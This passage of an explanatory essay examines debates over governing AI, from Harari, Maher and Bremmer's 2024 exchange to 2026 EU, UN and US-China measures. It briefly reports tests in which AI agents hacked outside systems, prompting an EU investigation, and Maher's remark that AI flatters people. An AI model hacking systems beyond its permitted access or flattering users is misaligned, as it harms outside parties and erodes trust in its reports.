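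Harari's point works better against someone who wants to abolish the UN than against Maher, who already wanted to keep it. If a good institution takes decades to build, it makes sense to keep a poor one and repair it. Judging by a single word, Maher seems to have doubted that the UN gets anything done. He had some grounds for this in the case of AI, because nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and both countries can veto any Security Council resolution that would bind those companies. Even António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had warned the General Assembly in 2023 that the choice was "reform or rupture", as GZERO Media recalled when it introduced his interview with Bremmer about AI.

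### Bremmer's stake and his arms control proposal

Bremmer, who was defending the UN, belonged to its advisory body on AI. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out that month, and he had chaired a public discussion of it at the UN the weekend before the broadcast. According to *What the UN sees in AI*, an article from Bremmer's company GZERO Media, the report recommended a global fund for AI, an AI office within the UN secretariat and an international scientific panel. The group thought existing frameworks were enough, so it did not ask for a new UN agency. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called it a "minor miracle" that the report was finished at all.

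None of these recommendations would let the UN inspect a company or forbid a model, so Maher could have cited the report to support his view. Bremmer could have replied that the group asked for what governments might accept. A scientific panel can't restrain anyone, but governments that disagree about what AI systems can do are unlikely to agree on how to regulate them.

President Biden had raised the same problem that Tuesday, when he warned the General Assembly about AI's risks and asked how the international community should govern it. He said what governments had done so far, including the Assembly's first resolution on AI that March, was a small part of what they needed to do.

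InsideHook doesn't explain the "two types of governance" that Bremmer mentioned when he called for American and Chinese talks on AI arms control. A year earlier, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), he and Mustafa Suleyman had proposed a global scientific body to establish the facts about AI and an arms control effort centred on the two powers. He may have meant these. If so, his defence of the UN was narrower than it sounds, since he expected Washington and Beijing to do the work Maher thought the UN couldn't do.

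An arms control agreement would require the two governments to agree on what to limit and have a way to check each other. Nuclear treaties limited missiles and launchers, which satellites and inspectors could count. An AI model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it, and further training can change what it does. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but the same data centre can serve a hospital or an army.

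When Bremmer spoke, American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Seven weeks after the panel, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably an easy promise, because neither government seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

### What Harari would regulate

Harari set out his proposals in *Nexus* and in a talk at the Commonwealth Club, a public forum in San Francisco, on October 3, 2024, six days after the panel. He wants to ban AI from posing as a person, make companies liable for what their algorithms do, and build institutions that can respond to dangers nobody foresaw. No written account describes him presenting these proposals to Maher, though the *Real Time* clip "No Free Speech for Bots" may concern the ban on posing as a person.

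In *Nexus* he supports that ban by comparing fake humans to counterfeit money. Counterfeiting has long been possible, but people can still trust money because states punish counterfeiters severely. He thinks states should treat fake humans the same way. Chatbots could still talk to people, as long as they identified themselves as chatbots.

The rule would require companies to label their chatbots and would require platforms to find unlabelled ones. California has had a limited version since 2019, covering bots that try to sell something or influence a vote. Honest companies can comply easily, but the rule is much harder to enforce against someone in another country running a downloaded model. Platforms could require every user to prove they are human, but some methods could expose dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to text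 that a person and a chatbot produced together. In 2023, a commenter on the economics website Econlib said he had drafted part of his comment with ChatGPT and then edited it until none of ChatGPT's sentences were left. He thought the basic argument was his own, "but maybe not".

To hold platforms liable for their algorithms, a court would have to separate the harm done by a post from the harm done by promoting it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, has made this difficult in the United States. It protects platforms from being sued over what their users write, and courts have mostly extended that protection to recommendations. But in August 2024, a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok over videos that its algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died imitating them. The judges reasoned that TikTok's selection of videos was its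 own expression, which is close to what Harari says about editors.

This approach works best when there is an identifiable victim and a short chain of events. It would be much harder to use in a case with as many causes as the violence in Myanmar. Companies afraid of lawsuits might also suppress anything controversial.

Harari's proposal for new institutions follows from his view that nobody can predict everything an AI agent will do. If he is right, any list of prohibited uses will leave out something important, so a country needs a body that can notice new dangers and act on them. Such a body would need staff who understand the technology, access to models before their release, and the authority to intervene without waiting for a new law. It would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees, and its staff might come to share those companies' views.

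This proposal is also in some tension with Harari's defence of the UN. If institutions take a long time to build, a new one may not be ready when the danger arrives. Giving new powers to an existing regulator would be faster, and the UN's advisers similarly decided against a new agency.

### Distrust of the state and rivalry between states

The economist Pierre Lemieux objects to the whole approach. He was responding at Econlib to an essay Harari wrote for *The Economist* in April 2023, not to *Nexus* or the panel. In that essay Harari called for an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. Lemieux describes a race between the development of AI and the education of the public, and he fears that AI will win. But he calls it a "tragic illusion" that a state in control of AI would protect people from the robots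 instead of "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". He thinks the risk is much lower if individuals, companies, decentralised governments and other institutions all have AI.

Lemieux also wrongly expected AI to improve slowly because of the cost of training, but his argument about the state doesn't depend on that prediction. If anything, faster progress makes it more important who controls the most capable systems.

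Harari could reply that regulating a product is different from controlling it. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but it doesn't own the drug or decide who takes it. He also shares much of Lemieux's fear. *Nexus* discusses at length how dictators could use AI to watch everyone constantly, which is one reason he wants many institutions that can correct one another instead of a single powerful one. This reply is fairly convincing where a company can challenge the regulator in independent courts, but much weaker in countries that lack them, and Lemieux would add that such courts may not last.

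Lemieux's alternative of spreading AI widely protects people against a monopoly, but it also makes Harari's other rules harder to enforce, because there are more people to hold responsible and some are impossible to find. He and Harari agree more about editors than about regulators. In the comments under his post, Lemieux wrote that competing private gatekeepers aren't bad, and that the *New York Times* is a more trustworthy source of information than the QAnon conspiracy movement.

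Rivalry between states is a more practical obstacle. A government that slows its own companies may only help a competitor, and each government can use the other as an excuse. Harari argues in *Nexus* that cooperation doesn't require a world government or an end to competition. He compares it to football's World Cup, in which national teams compete hard but first agree on the rules. The comparison shows that rivals can share rules when they all want the game to go on. But a company can train a model in private, without the referee and crowd present at a football match. Rules for AI would therefore need some form of inspection, which governments often resist.

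### What governments had done by December 2026

The European Union has the strongest new powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the tests in which their AI agents hacked outside systems.

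That case illustrates Harari's point about unforeseen dangers. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers these tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026). The exemption makes sense if AI can only do harm once customers use it, but these agents did harm before that. Whether the Commission can still act will show how much freedom regulators have under a law that others wrote in advance.

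The UN has done much of what its advisers recommended, but it still can't make companies do anything. Its 40-member scientific panel, whose members serve independently of governments and companies, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. In his opening speech there, published in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres drew on the panel's work to warn that AI is spreading too fast for institutions to keep up, that a few companies and countries hold most of the power over it, and that machine-made lies now persuade as well as the truth. He said that AI systems "are no longer tools awaiting instruction" and that existing institutions aren't ready for "machines that decide". Harari drew almost exactly the same distinction for Maher, though nothing indicates that Guterres took it from him.

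Guterres also asked for common methods of testing the most advanced systems and for a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system children can access before releasing it. The global fund was still being planned, and he said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for it. Nearly two years after the advisers' report, the UN had a group of experts and a forum, which was due to meet again in New York in 2027.

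The UN's record on autonomous weapons is better evidence for Maher's side. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that international law must ban machines that choose and kill their targets without human control. That November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to begin developing rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Military AI has changed far more in those 13 years than the negotiations have, which weakens the reply Harari could make, that such agreements take a long time.

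On November 23 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on December 31, so a successor will have to pursue it. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

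The United States and China have made some progress with each other, though the American position was unclear in September 2026. President Trump rejected calls for more oversight after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the leading companies to slow down, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026). Ten days later, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump's government was discussing guardrails with Beijing.

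After a summit in Washington that week, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

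On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

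This is closer to a hotline than to the arms control Bremmer asked for, because it doesn't limit what either country may build. It could still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before signing their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. But if talks on AI move at the same pace, an agreement would come in the mid-2030s, and the systems it covered would have little in common with today's.

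### Where Harari and Maher stood in 2026

On October 5, 2026, Harari appeared at the Union Chapel in London with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She asked him whether AI development should be stopped or paused. In the extract published by The Nerve, he answered that this was "obviously not what we advocate", because AI can do a lot of good in medicine, transport and education. He wanted companies to use the AI they already have for these purposes rather than race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called the race unsafe and "ideological, almost religious".

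This goes beyond his 2024 proposals, which mostly concerned how companies may use AI and what they owe for the harm it does. Now he also wants to limit what they build. That limit may be the hardest of his ideas to carry out, because a general model that gets better at medical research tends to get better at other things too, and someone would have to decide when a company must stop. The limit would also have to bind both the United States and China, so it depends more on international agreement than anything he proposed in *Nexus* did.

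Maher heard a similar case on *Real Time* in 2026 from Tristan Harris, who warned that AI was heading towards an "anti-human future" in which five companies could hold all the wealth in the economy. Harris called for wider public understanding of AI, international limits on some types of it and much more regulation, according to InsideHook's *Bill Maher Discussed AI and the “Anti-Human Future”*. When they asked the studio audience whether anyone was comfortable with where AI was going, nobody was. These were mostly Harris's views, but the recap records no objection from Maher, who had been much less patient with the UN.

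Maher gave his own view of AI that spring in his closing commentary, on a night when he interviewed the journalist Kara Swisher about rich men who want to live forever. He said he had expected AI to have "figured out cancer by now", but instead it wrote people's emails and flattered them. According to InsideHook's *Bill Maher on AI*, he called AI programs "geniuses" but also "psychopaths", and the security risks of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had increased his concern. This is probably the commentary in which, as TheWrap reported, he called for a shutdown.

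By 2026, Maher was asking for more than Harari, who had ruled out a general halt. A halt would need more international cooperation than any of Harari's proposals, because Chinese companies could carry on if only American ones stopped. Neither account of the commentary reports who Maher thought could make both countries stop.
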